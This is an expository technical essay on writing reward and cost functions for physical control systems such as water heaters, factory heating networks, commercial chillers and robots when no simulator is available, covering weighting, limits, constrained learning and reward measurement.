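# Designing reward functions for physical control systems without a simulator

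## What a reward function is, and what a simulator does for its designer

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a machine's behaviour, high for steps the designer likes and low for the rest. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller uses these numbers to improve by trial and error. Engineers who compute controllers from equations also need such a rule, but usually write it as a cost to minimise. Designers tend to find a good rule by writing one, training a controller on it in a simulator (a computer model of the physical system), watching how the controller behaves and revising the rule. Many robots, plants and buildings have no adequate simulator, so designers have to try each revision on the real equipment.

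### One tank of water

A domestic hot-water tank is enough to introduce the basic terms. *Deadline-Aware, Energy-Efficient Control of Domestic Immersion Hot Water Heaters* (Khan, Pradeep and Brusey, 2026) simulates one that holds 50 kg of water in a room at 20 °C. Every two minutes, the controller decides whether the tank's 6 kW heater is on or off. In the main example, the water starts at 20 °C, and the controller should have it at 60 °C two hours later, using as little electricity as possible.

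The *policy* is the rule that turns what the controller observes (water temperature, room temperature, target, time left) into "on" or "off". A *trajectory* is the record of one run, here sixty temperatures and sixty switch settings. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = -\alpha E_t - \beta\,|T_{\text{target}} - T_{t+1}|,$$

where $E_t$ is the energy used in that step and the second term applies only at the deadline. With the published weights, two minutes of heating costs about 0.013 and each degree of error at the deadline costs 0.03. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the trajectory, and the learner maximises the return. The *task metric* is what the household cares about: whether the water is within a degree or so of 60 °C, and how many kilowatt-hours it took. Nothing guarantees that a higher return means a better task metric. Making the two agree is the designer's job.

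In this case they agree well. The trained policy leaves the heater off for most of the two hours and heats at the end, because a hot tank loses heat to the room. It used 3.23 kWh, less than half the energy used by a simple rule that heats at once and then holds the temperature. The policy learned to wait because waiting increases the total reward, even though no term rewards it directly.

Many learners also *discount*: they multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. This keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, but it can change which policy is best. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line of positions 0 to 5, with its goal at 5 and a cost per step of one more than its position. Without discounting, walking from 0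 to the goal costs 15 in total and nothing afterwards, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so the robot should walk. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking costs 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

### The same problem with the sign reversed

Control engineers minimise cost and reinforcement learners maximise reward. If $r = -c$, the two objectives are one quantity with opposite signs, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write out:

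$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = -V(\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the state of the system and $a_t$ the action. Georgiev and colleagues prove that a policy minimises the cost exactly when it maximises the reward, for any objective that is linear in the sequence of step costs. Such objectives include plain totals, discounted totals and long-run averages. Whatever holds for writing a cost function therefore also holds for writing a reward.

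The two fields differ more in their habits than in their mathematics. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control method, the designer picks two matrices $Q$ and $R$ and minimises the sum of $s^\top Q s + a^\top R a$, where the first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises effort. Hand-written costs like this are ordinary. Georgiev and colleagues object to the looser practice of inventing rewards to "motivate" a robot and adjusting them until it behaves. They prefer what they call truecost, measured in physical units or money. For the tank, this settles only part of the reward, because electricity has a price but a lukewarm bath does not, and somebody still has to decide how many joules a degree is worth.

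### Why designers revise rewards

A designer specifies the reward for each time step, but the behaviour depends on the sum over all the steps. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives three reasons why the effect of changing a reward function is hard to predict: rewards accumulate over time in unintuitive ways, discounting distorts them, and the terms compete with one another.

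The tank has only two terms, and it is already awkward. Suppose the designer decides that electricity matters more and raises the energy weight $\alpha$. Arithmetic on the equations of Khan and colleagues, for the two-hour task with no discounting and a perfect learner, gives this:

| Energy weight | Two-minute heating steps under the best policy | Water at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as published | 17 | 60 °C |
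| × 2 | 17 | 60 °C |
| × 4 | 15 | 57 °C |
| × 6 | 6 | 38 °C |
| × 8 | 0 | 20 °C |

Doubling the weight has no effect. Multiplying it by eight makes never heating the best policy, because the penalty for a heating step is now 0.102, while the step removes at most 3.3 degrees of error, which reduces the error penalty by only 0.098. A designer who had tried only the weights in the first two rows would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

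A related failure is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the written reward but fails to achieve the designer's purpose. If the reward used a thermometer near the top of the tank, a policy that heated only the top layer would earn the full reward but leave the household with only a few litres of hot water.

Designers therefore revise the reward repeatedly. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, describe the usual robotics workflow as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a policy on the current reward. In the outer one, an engineer scores that policy on the original task, without the added help, then revises the reward and other settings such as the starting states. Language models can now write the candidate rewards, which speeds up drafting but not training. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches over rewards that a language model proposes, still has to train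 policies repeatedly. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one.

### What the simulator supplies

Anyone with the tank's equation can fill in the table above in a few minutes. Without it, each row requires training on a real tank. Khan and colleagues' policy took 2.1 million steps to settle, which would take eight years at two minutes a step.

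A simulator's most obvious benefit is speed, much of which comes from running many copies at once. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes simulators that run batches of robots in parallel on a graphics processor and train a policy in minutes rather than the days it used to take. There is usually only one physical plant, so its designer can try five rewards only one after another, while the seasons and the wear on the equipment change between the first and the fifth.

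A controller can still learn on the real hardware. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015) reports a learning controller on a physical heater in a laboratory, using an algorithm that needs far less data. Over 40 days it cut the cost of energy by 15% against the standard thermostat, or by 28% excluding the first ten days of exploration. The result is good, but that single comparison took 40 days. Training on hardware can also be faster than training in simulation where the physics is fast and the simulation slow. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) argues that training directly on the accelerator would shorten the total time to deployment, partly because a policy trained there needs no transfer.

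Failures in a simulator damage no equipment and hurt nobody. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which on hardware would mean months of continuous operation, with mechanical wear, the risk of wrecking the robot and a person standing by throughout. Without a simulator, the designer also loses the usual way to find a flaw in a reward, which is to see the bad behaviour it produces, because operators of real equipment have to prevent that behaviour.

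*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) lists instant resets to the same initial state, and initial states that are easy to vary, among the features of simulation that the real world lacks. Without them, someone has to put the robot back after every attempt, and policies trained with different rewards are harder to compare. For example, a tank that starts at 35 °C needs less heating than one that starts at 20 °C, so its return is higher whichever reward trained the policy.

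Finally, a simulator can provide its exact state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists contact forces, object positions and exact velocities among the variables that a simulator exposes and a physical robot often cannot measure directly. A designer who needs one of these variables for a reward term, but has no simulator, has to add a sensor, estimate the quantity or drop the term. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016) gives an early example from a driving task. Its method could not read the car's distance to the roadside from a simulator, so it trained a neural network to score camera images for whether the car was in the right lane.

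### Three ways to lack a simulator

In some cases no simulator exists because nobody knows how to model the system well enough. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the examples of a data centre's cooling plant and the handling of deformable objects. It also lists tasks that vary too much, such as a robot arm assembling arbitrary objects, where each object would need its own model.

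In others a simulator exists but is too inaccurate. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports on a factory heating network where a controller trained in a calibrated model beat the existing rules in simulation but did worse than they did on four of five measures in the building. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy may score well in simulation only by exploiting the model's errors. This is more misleading than added noise, and may lead the designer to change a sound reward or keep a flawed one.

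In the remaining case, a simulator costs too much. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, worked on a Canadian drinking-water plant with 480 sensor values arriving every second. They had no high-fidelity simulator "nor the resources to commission one". Running such a plant can already take up to 30% of a town's budget. In robotics, most of the cost is labour. According to *SLAC* (2025), people must build digital versions of the robot and every object, then repeatedly adjust their physical properties until they match the real ones.

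An inaccurate simulator will still expose a reward under which the heater never comes on, though it can't be used to tune a weight to within 10%. Building a missing simulator may also take less work than it seems. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) recommends modelling only the part of the dynamics that matters to the task, and found that even a simple model can yield usable policies if it captures the main sources of uncertainty. The tank model above is one line of physics, but there is no obvious model that simple for the water plant, whose river changes with snowmelt, rainfall and farming upstream.

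### How the complaint took shape

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside research, including vague rewards. The lack of a simulator was not on the list, but they gave it as a reason why several of the obstacles matter. In the systems they considered, "there is rarely a good simulator", so all learning and exploration had to happen on the real system, at its own pace and within its safety limits. They also wrote that owners often have no clear picture of what they want optimised, and that once a controller improves one metric, owners discover others they wanted to preserve. Much of the work of deployment therefore went into formulating the reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommended reporting each component of the reward separately so that owners can see which compromises the policy makes.

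A longer follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), tested leading algorithms under these obstacles. It had to add the obstacles artificially in a simulator, and the algorithms failed quickly even when the combined disturbances were mild.

That picture is much more out of date about learning than about rewards. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical robot platforms and identifies ordinary design choices that make learning on hardware stable, though in a setting that also draws on simulation. On rewards, Lademann and colleagues (2026) still list the weighting of conflicting objectives among the open difficulties.

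### Five claims in one

The claim that hand-written rewards are impractical without a simulator combines five claims, and one can be true of a given system when the others are not.

- The reward is hard to state. The owners cannot say what they want, or cannot say how much of one thing they would give up for another. For the tank this comes down to one exchange rate between joules and degrees.
- It is hard to measure. The designer can write the term down, but no instrument on the real equipment reports the quantity in it.
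- It is hard to learn from. A *sparse* reward comes only at rare events such as success, and a learner may never stumble on one; a *dense* reward comes at most steps. When Park and colleagues replaced the dense reward for a simulated robot hand with a sparse one, its score fell from 38,777 to 0. For a simulated humanoid the same change cost less than a third of the score, so the size of this problem depends heavily on the task.
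- It is hard to check. Before anything runs, the designer has only the formula and perhaps some old recordings from which to tell whether the highest-scoring behaviour is the wanted one.
- It is costly to tune. Each correction to a weight means more time on the real system, and as the tank's table shows, the first few corrections may teach the designer nothing.

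## Choosing the terms, the weights and the limits

A designer without a simulator can still settle much of a reward on paper, before the equipment runs at all. The work has four steps:

1. List the outcomes that matter to the people who own or use the system.
2. Find a measurable quantity for each outcome.
3. Put the quantities on a common scale.
4. Decide which of them the controller may trade against one another, and which are limits that it should respect whatever it would gain by crossing them.

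Steps 3 and 4 need numbers that no instrument reports.

### From outcomes to quantities

A Technion lecture gives the example of two connected water tanks, where the controller adjusts the flow into one so that both levels settle at set heights. The lecture lists three things to penalise: the squared deviation of each level from its target, the squared change in the inflow, and a measure of how far the two levels move out of step. A designer can compute all three from two level gauges and the inflow setting. The penalties conflict because a faster response requires larger changes in the inflow.

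The factory heating network in Darmstadt that Lademann and colleagues studied is a larger case. Two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity, and a boiler supply hot water to production lines and buildings, with tanks to store heat in between. The operator has five objectives:

| Objective | Quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Low operating cost | cents per kilowatt-hour, covering electricity, gas and maintenance |
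| Security of supply | degrees by which the top of the buffer tank falls below its target (70 °C in production, 55 °C otherwise) |
| Energy efficiency | useful heat and electricity produced, divided by gas and electricity consumed |
| Little wear | average time a heat and power unit runs before it stops; the manufacturer asks for at least 3 hours |
| Low emissions | grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour |

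Even choosing what to measure takes judgement. Only water below the target temperature counts as a failure of supply, so a plain squared error would have been the wrong measure, because it penalises hot and cold alike. The objectives also conflict, since the units earn most when electricity is expensive, but starting them for every price peak wears them out.

### A quadratic cost worked by hand

Control engineers have a standard way of putting unlike quantities on one scale, and for a simple system they can calculate what the resulting weights will do. Take a system whose rate of change equals the control input, $\dot{x} = u$. For example, $x$ could be a cart's distance from a mark and $u$ the speed that its motor gives it. With single numbers $q$ and $r$ in place of the matrices $Q$ and $R$, the linear-quadratic regulator's cost for the error $x$ and the effort $u$ is

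$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(q\,x^2 + r\,u^2\right)dt.$$

Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, $u = -kx$, where $k$ is called the gain. The error then decays as $x(t) = x_0 e^{-kt}$, and putting this into the integral gives

$$J = \frac{x_0^2}{2}\left(\frac{q}{k} + r\,k\right).$$

A higher gain reduces the first term, because the error disappears sooner, and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative $-q/k^2 + r$ is zero, which is at

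$$k = \sqrt{q/r}.$$

*Optimization-Based Control* (Murray, 2010), a set of Caltech lecture notes, gives the general theorem for linear systems. The theorem leads to the same gain here and shows that no other control law has a lower cost. The gain depends only on the ratio of the weights and is proportional to its square root, so the designer has to quadruple $q$ to double the gain.

Designers usually pick $q$ and $r$ by Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of the quantity it penalizes. If the largest acceptable error is 2 and the motor's maximum effort is 5, then $q = 1/2^2 = 0.25$, $r = 1/5^2 = 0.04$, and the gain is $\sqrt{0.25/0.04} = 2.5$. At an error of 2, this controller applies an effort of 5. With time in seconds, the error shrinks by about 63% every 0.4 seconds.

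The textbook chapter *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* explains that the rule scales each term so that it equals 1 at its largest acceptable value. This matters most when the terms have very different raw values because of their units, such as millimetres and kilowatts. The chapter also says that the rule is often only the starting point for trial-and-error design.

Murray's notes make that trial and error an explicit second step, and their example of a hovering jet needs it. Murray treats a sideways error of 1 cm, a vertical error of 10 cm and a tilt of 5° as equally bad, so the squared sideways error gets 100 times the weight of the vertical one. The jet then moves sideways much faster than with equal weights, but it oscillates a little and needs quite large forces. Murray could find this out by solving the equations again.

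### The same weights on an unknown system

The gain of 2.5 depends on the system as much as on the weights. Suppose the error also changes by itself, so that $\dot{x} = ax + u$. With a positive $a$ the error grows if left alone, like the lean of a falling pole. With a negative $a$ it dies away. Murray's theorem now gives $k = a + \sqrt{a^2 + q/r}$, and the same two weights produce very different controllers:

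| $a$ | Gain | Effort at an error of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

In the bottom row, the controller calls for nearly three times the effort the motor can supply, even though the designer derived the weight on effort from the motor's maximum. A designer who doesn't know $a$ can't tell which row applies. The weights still make an error of 2 as bad as an effort of 5, but the designer can't use them to predict what the controller will do.

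The initial weights in Bryson's rule can be calculated without a model. Each weight is the inverse square of a tolerance, and the tolerances come from the owner and the equipment's data sheet. Adjusting the weights afterwards requires either the equations or the real system.

The formula describes the best policy, but a learning controller may settle on a worse one. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so even a correct reward can lead to bad behaviour. The designer ends up looking for a reward that makes one particular algorithm produce something satisfactory. After a failed trial on hardware, the designer may not know whether to change the weights or the algorithm.

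### Matching a term to its working range

A single term can also be badly scaled. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a computer model of a large cooling plant, built at DeepMind, with this basic reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{W/\alpha + 1}.$$

Here $W$ is the power the plant draws, in kilowatts, and $\alpha$ is a constant. They wanted a reward that falls as power rises, equals 1 when the power is zero, and changes noticeably over the range in which the plant works. Any positive $\alpha$ meets the first two requirements, but the last depends on its value:

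| Power (kW) | Reward with $\alpha = 1$ | Reward with $\alpha = 1000$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.250 |

With $\alpha = 1$ the reward is nearly flat from 10 to 3,000 kW. Cutting the power from 3,000 to 1,000 kW raises it by less than 0.001, which noise can easily hide from a learner. With $\alpha = 1000$ the same cut raises the reward by 0.25. A few weeks of readings from the plant's power meter are enough to choose this constant without a simulator.

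Because the formula's curve flattens at high power, though, the total reward does not measure total energy. With $\alpha = 1000$, two steps at 1,000 kW earn 0.5 each, for a total of 1. One step at zero and one at 3,000 kW earn a total of 1.25, although they use 50% more energy. A plant that swung between off and full power would therefore get a higher total reward than a steady one, unless limits on the water temperature prevented the swings. A reward of $-W/1000$ would also bring the numbers into a convenient range, and it would keep the total proportional to the energy used. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant never changes which policy is best.

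The sign of the reward also matters when breaking a limit ends the run. In the tasks of Chervonyi and colleagues, breaking some limits ends the run, and every step earns a positive reward, so a learner that breaks one of those limits loses the rewards from the remaining steps. If the reward were minus the energy used, ending early would avoid the negative rewards from those steps, and the best policy might be to break the limit at once. Roy and colleagues warn about this effect and about its opposite, in which a learner puts off finishing to collect more bonuses. One remedy is an explicit penalty for ending early, which the Darmstadt reward includes.

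### Weighing warmth and wear against money

The Darmstadt reward is a weighted sum of costs. Electricity, gas and maintenance are already measured in money, so nobody has to choose weights for them. Four other terms have no price, so each needs a weight to convert it into money: water below its target temperature, each switch-on, running times that are too short, and the early end of a training run. Efficiency and emissions have no terms of their own in the published list and seem to count only through the fuel and electricity bills.

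The designers used the factory's existing rule-based controller as a reference to keep the weights realistic. Lademann and colleagues don't give the calculation, but the idea suits a plant without a simulator because the operating records already exist. If the existing rules start the units six times a day and the owner is satisfied, a weight that penalizes six starts more than the day's gas must be wrong.

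The designers also turned two requirements into limits. Once a heat and power unit starts, the controller cannot stop it for three hours. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the old rules take over until it returns.

The Darmstadt team did have a simulator, which took a lot of work to build. They wrote it in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems, using a library made for plants of this kind. They also modelled the local controllers that run each machine, although manufacturers often don't disclose how these work. After they calibrated the model against measurements, its totals over a two-day test were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements. A new machine or electricity tariff may mean adapting the model and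 retraining the controller.

Lademann and colleagues compared the learned controller with the old rules over 90 simulated days and 3 real ones:

| Measure | Simulated: rules | Simulated: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
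| Average running time (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller earned a higher total reward than the rules, partly by running the units for 4.4 hours at a time instead of 15.6. The shorter runs are still above the manufacturer's minimum, but they cause extra wear. The weight on switching was supposed to reflect whether an owner would accept that wear for an 18% lower operating cost. The total reward alone would not have shown this trade-off.

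On the real plant, the temperature shortfall was three times as large under the controller trained on the hand-written reward as under the rules, and this accounts for most of the difference in reward. The two reward totals are not strictly comparable, since the runs began from different tank temperatures, but they agree with four of the five separate measures. The lower total therefore seems to reflect a real failure of the trained controller rather than a fault in the reward.

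Lademann and colleagues give several connected reasons. The learned controller kept one of the two heat and power units off throughout, repeatedly switched the heat store between charging and discharging, and made no use of changes in the electricity price. It received no forecasts, the discount factor undervalued later savings, the weights may have put too little emphasis on long-term cost, and the simulator had errors. With so many possible causes, a designer can't learn much about the weights from a three-day trial.

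### One reward and 24 predicted limits

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used no penalty weights in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that makes building controls, let a learning controller run the chillers that produce cold water for air conditioning at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team had no high-fidelity simulator. The DeepMind model from the same year takes about ten seconds to simulate five minutes, and Chervonyi and colleagues, who built it, left its use with a real facility to future work.

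The reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy the plant used. Everything else the owners cared about became a limit, with 59 limits on the settings the controller could choose and 24 on the sensor readings that would follow.

The team found penalty values for the sensor limits "very hard to elicit", although penalties might have seemed a natural choice because the owners could tolerate an occasional small breach. A facility manager can say that the supply water should stay below 45 °F, but is unlikely to know how many kilowatt-hours it would be worth using to avoid ten minutes at 46 °F.

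A limit on a setting is easy to enforce, since the controller can simply leave out any setting that breaks it. A limit on a sensor reading requires a prediction. Every five minutes, the program worked as follows:

1. It generated combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running, and kept only those that satisfied all 59 setting limits. Typically about 100,000 combinations remained.
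2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes for each combination, together with the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited sensors would reach. The networks had the same design but different starting weights, and learned from the plant's own data.
3. The program took the mean of the ten predictions and their standard deviation, which measures how far the networks disagree. It discarded a combination if the mean plus one standard deviation was over the limit.
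4. From what was left, it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding one standard deviation as a charge for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it chose at random, favouring combinations that looked cheap or about which the networks disagreed, in order to gather useful data.
5. If no combination was left, the building's ordinary controller took over.

If the limit is 45 °F and the predicted mean is 44.2 °F, a combination with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F passes, because the mean plus one standard deviation is 44.7 °F. With a standard deviation of 1.0 °F, the total is 45.2 °F and the combination fails. The program never adds energy and temperature together, so nobody has to choose a weight to convert degrees into energy.

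The team retrained the networks every day. For three months at each site, the learning controller and Trane's ordinary one ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learning controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the ordinary controller, which Trane had tuned beforehand. Both controllers broke the sensor limits about equally often.

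These trials are good evidence that a hand-written reward can work without a simulator. The reward was a single line in physical units, and the system using it outperformed an industry-standard controller in two occupied buildings. The trials are also evidence against penalty weights, because an experienced team with access to the plant's engineers could not find values for them. The trials don't show that limits save more energy than well-chosen penalties would have, because nobody compared the two, and three months was too short to test each design choice separately.

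The method suits cooling because the main objective is already metered and the other requirements have natural thresholds. The hot-water tank is similar. Its designer could minimize electricity use, subject to the water being within a degree of 60 °C at the deadline. This replaces the awkward exchange rate between joules and degrees with a tolerance that a household can actually state. Emissions in Darmstadt are harder to treat this way because lower is always better and there is no natural threshold for what is acceptable.

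### Letting the learner set the weights

Luo and colleagues applied their limits each time the controller chose an action. Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limits into the training objective instead. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J_R(\pi)$ among those that satisfy

$$J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $C_k$ is the cost attached to requirement $k$, $J_{C_k}$ is its expected total and $d_k$ is the threshold. A common way to solve this problem combines everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

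$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

The numbers $\lambda_k$, called multipliers, do the job of penalty weights, but the algorithm sets them. After each round of training it measures how far the policy is from each threshold and updates

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose a robot may spend 1% of its time on forbidden ground and $\eta$ is 2. If it spends 6% there, the penalty rises by 0.10. If it spends 0.5%, the penalty falls by 0.01, which leaves the learner freer to pursue the main task.

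When the designer sets a limit on effort, the algorithm finds the corresponding ratio of weights, and the cart from the quadratic example shows that the correspondence is exact. The cart starts with an error of 2, and the goal is to minimize total squared error while keeping total squared effort to at most 5. A gain of $k$ uses a total squared effort of $2k$, so the limit allows a gain of 2.5, the same as Bryson's rule gave. The multiplier that produces this gain is 0.16, which equals the earlier ratio $r/q = 0.04/0.25$.

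Roy and colleagues measured how hard such exchange rates are to find by hand. Their test was a simulated navigation task, part of work done at the video-game company Ubisoft. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward subtracted a fixed penalty at every step that broke a requirement. For each penalty they tried seven values, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times it, and trained a policy on every combination:

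| Requirements | Policies trained | Policies that met them and did the task well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each policy trained for 3 million steps. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 42 hours for one run and 85 days for all 49 runs.

Grid search is crude, and an engineer watching the results would abandon hopeless regions early. Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge and better search methods help. Seven values spread over a hundredfold range could also miss a narrow band of good ones, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that no good penalties exist. The results also come from a single task in a game, with strict requirements. But the share of good combinations falls steeply as requirements are added. Even with two requirements, a designer picking untried combinations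 at random would need about 17 attempts on average to find a good one.

The same requirements were much easier to express as limits. Roy and colleagues defined each cost as 1 when the character does a certain thing and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of time spent doing it. The 1% threshold for lava therefore comes directly from the requirement. With one limit at a time, the method met the limit and learned the task.

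With five limits at once, the learner found a trivial way to satisfy them all but never managed the task, because any move towards the goal would have broken some limits for a while. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a limit that required the character to reach the goal in 99% of attempts. The learner then met every limit and reached the goal within a run of 10 million steps, about as long as three or four runs from the grid. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which includes this work, nonetheless concludes that no single method of specifying rewards suits every application.

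This method is risky on real equipment because a multiplier rises only after the policy has broken the limit, so the learner discovers limits by breaking them. Roy and colleagues aimed for good behaviour at the end of training and did not try to guarantee it during training. The filter in the cooling trials, by contrast, applied to every action from the first day. Where one breach could wreck a machine, the designer needs a similar filter or fallback rules outside the learner, whatever the training method.

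### Thresholds and predictions

A designer who uses limits doesn't have to weigh the terms against each other, but still has to choose the thresholds. A sensible threshold may be hard to guess when the cost is not simply the share of time a condition holds. Roy and colleagues mention earlier research in which the experimenters first had to train a learner without limits to see what values the costs usually took. On a real plant, this would require an extra trial, although records of the existing controller may provide the same information.

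A threshold can also be impossible to meet. If the cart's error grows by itself with $a = 3$, no controller can bring it from 2 to zero with a total squared effort below 24. A budget of 5, which was reasonable for the original cart, then has no solution, and a designer who doesn't know $a$ can't know this in advance. The multiplier for such a limit keeps rising as long as training continues. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring their character never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew until learning collapsed, and it stayed too large for the learner to recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task always add up to 1 prevented the collapse.

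In the cooling trials, limits that were each reasonable sometimes conflicted, leaving no combination of settings that satisfied all of them, and the team had to work out with Trane which ones clashed. Limits that were too tight but didn't conflict were harder to notice. The team found several by comparing the learning controller's choices with those of the ordinary controller, which had used settings the learning controller would have picked if the limits had allowed them. Facility managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance. One temperature limit turned out to be a nested formula involving six other quantities.

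Limits therefore need revising on the real system, much as weights do, but errors in them are easier to trace. If the limits leave no allowed settings, or a particular limit blocks a sensible choice, the engineers have a specific problem to discuss with the owner. A poor weight only shifts the behaviour somewhat, and any of several weights could be responsible.

The remaining difficulty is prediction. Early versions of the cooling networks had low average errors, but their forecasts hardly depended on the settings. The ordinary controller had hardly varied many of those settings in the recorded data, so the networks could predict well from the weather and the cooling demand alone. Such a network gives nearly the same forecast for every combination of settings, so the filter passes nearly all of them or nearly none. The safety margin doesn't help, because the standard deviation across the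 ten networks is small when they share a mistake.

The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what the engineers expected. To correct it, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when the learning controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller. The forecasts still reached only 15 minutes ahead. A chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision to stop one depended on demand well beyond the next 15 minutes. The team therefore used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

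## Measuring the reward on real equipment

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and the reward is minus the distance between them. In a simulator this takes one line of code, because the program already stores both positions. On a real robot, a program has to find the cup in a camera image, estimate how far away it is, convert the result into the robot's coordinates and handle moments when the gripper hides the cup. Each step adds error. For example, if someone knocks the camera by one degree, the measured position of a cup a metre away shifts by about 17 mm.

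Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, note that even a perfectly defined reward takes significant engineering to measure. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), reviewing their own robot experiments in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that measuring the reward may require a hand-built perception system, even though avoiding one is part of the appeal of learning directly from camera images.

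### Where the number can come from

The most direct solution is to add a sensor. Ibarz and colleagues describe one project in which a robot learned to open a door while a motion sensor measured the angles of the door and its handle. In another, a motion-capture system measured how fast a four-legged robot walked.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, needed the walking speed of a small humanoid on a treadmill. The robot's body hardly moves relative to the room, so motion capture would report a speed near zero. They hung the robot by elastic ropes from a robot arm with a force sensor. A control loop used the force and the robot's tilt to adjust the belt until it kept pace with the robot, and the belt speed $v$ then went into the reward:

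$$r = \exp\left(-100\,(v - v_{\text{target}})^2\right).$$

With a target of 0.15 m/s, walking at 0.10 m/s earns a reward of 0.78 and standing still earns 0.11. The robot started with a policy trained in simulation and doubled its speed after 20 minutes of training on the treadmill. The training required an industrial arm, a force sensor and a motorised treadmill, although the robot itself costs less than $6,000.

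*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2020) argues that fitting sensors to every environment is tedious and doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for a robot that should keep learning in people's homes. It matters less if training ends before deployment, because a finished policy no longer needs the reward. For example, one practice door with a sensor may be enough to train a robot that later uses a camera to open other doors.

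Some machines already produce a signal that can be used as a reward. The cooling plants in Luo and colleagues' study had power meters. Ibarz and colleagues report that the robots in a large grasping project checked how far the gripper had closed and compared images with and without the grasped object. The two checks complement each other because a thin object may leave the fingers almost shut, as if the grasp had failed.

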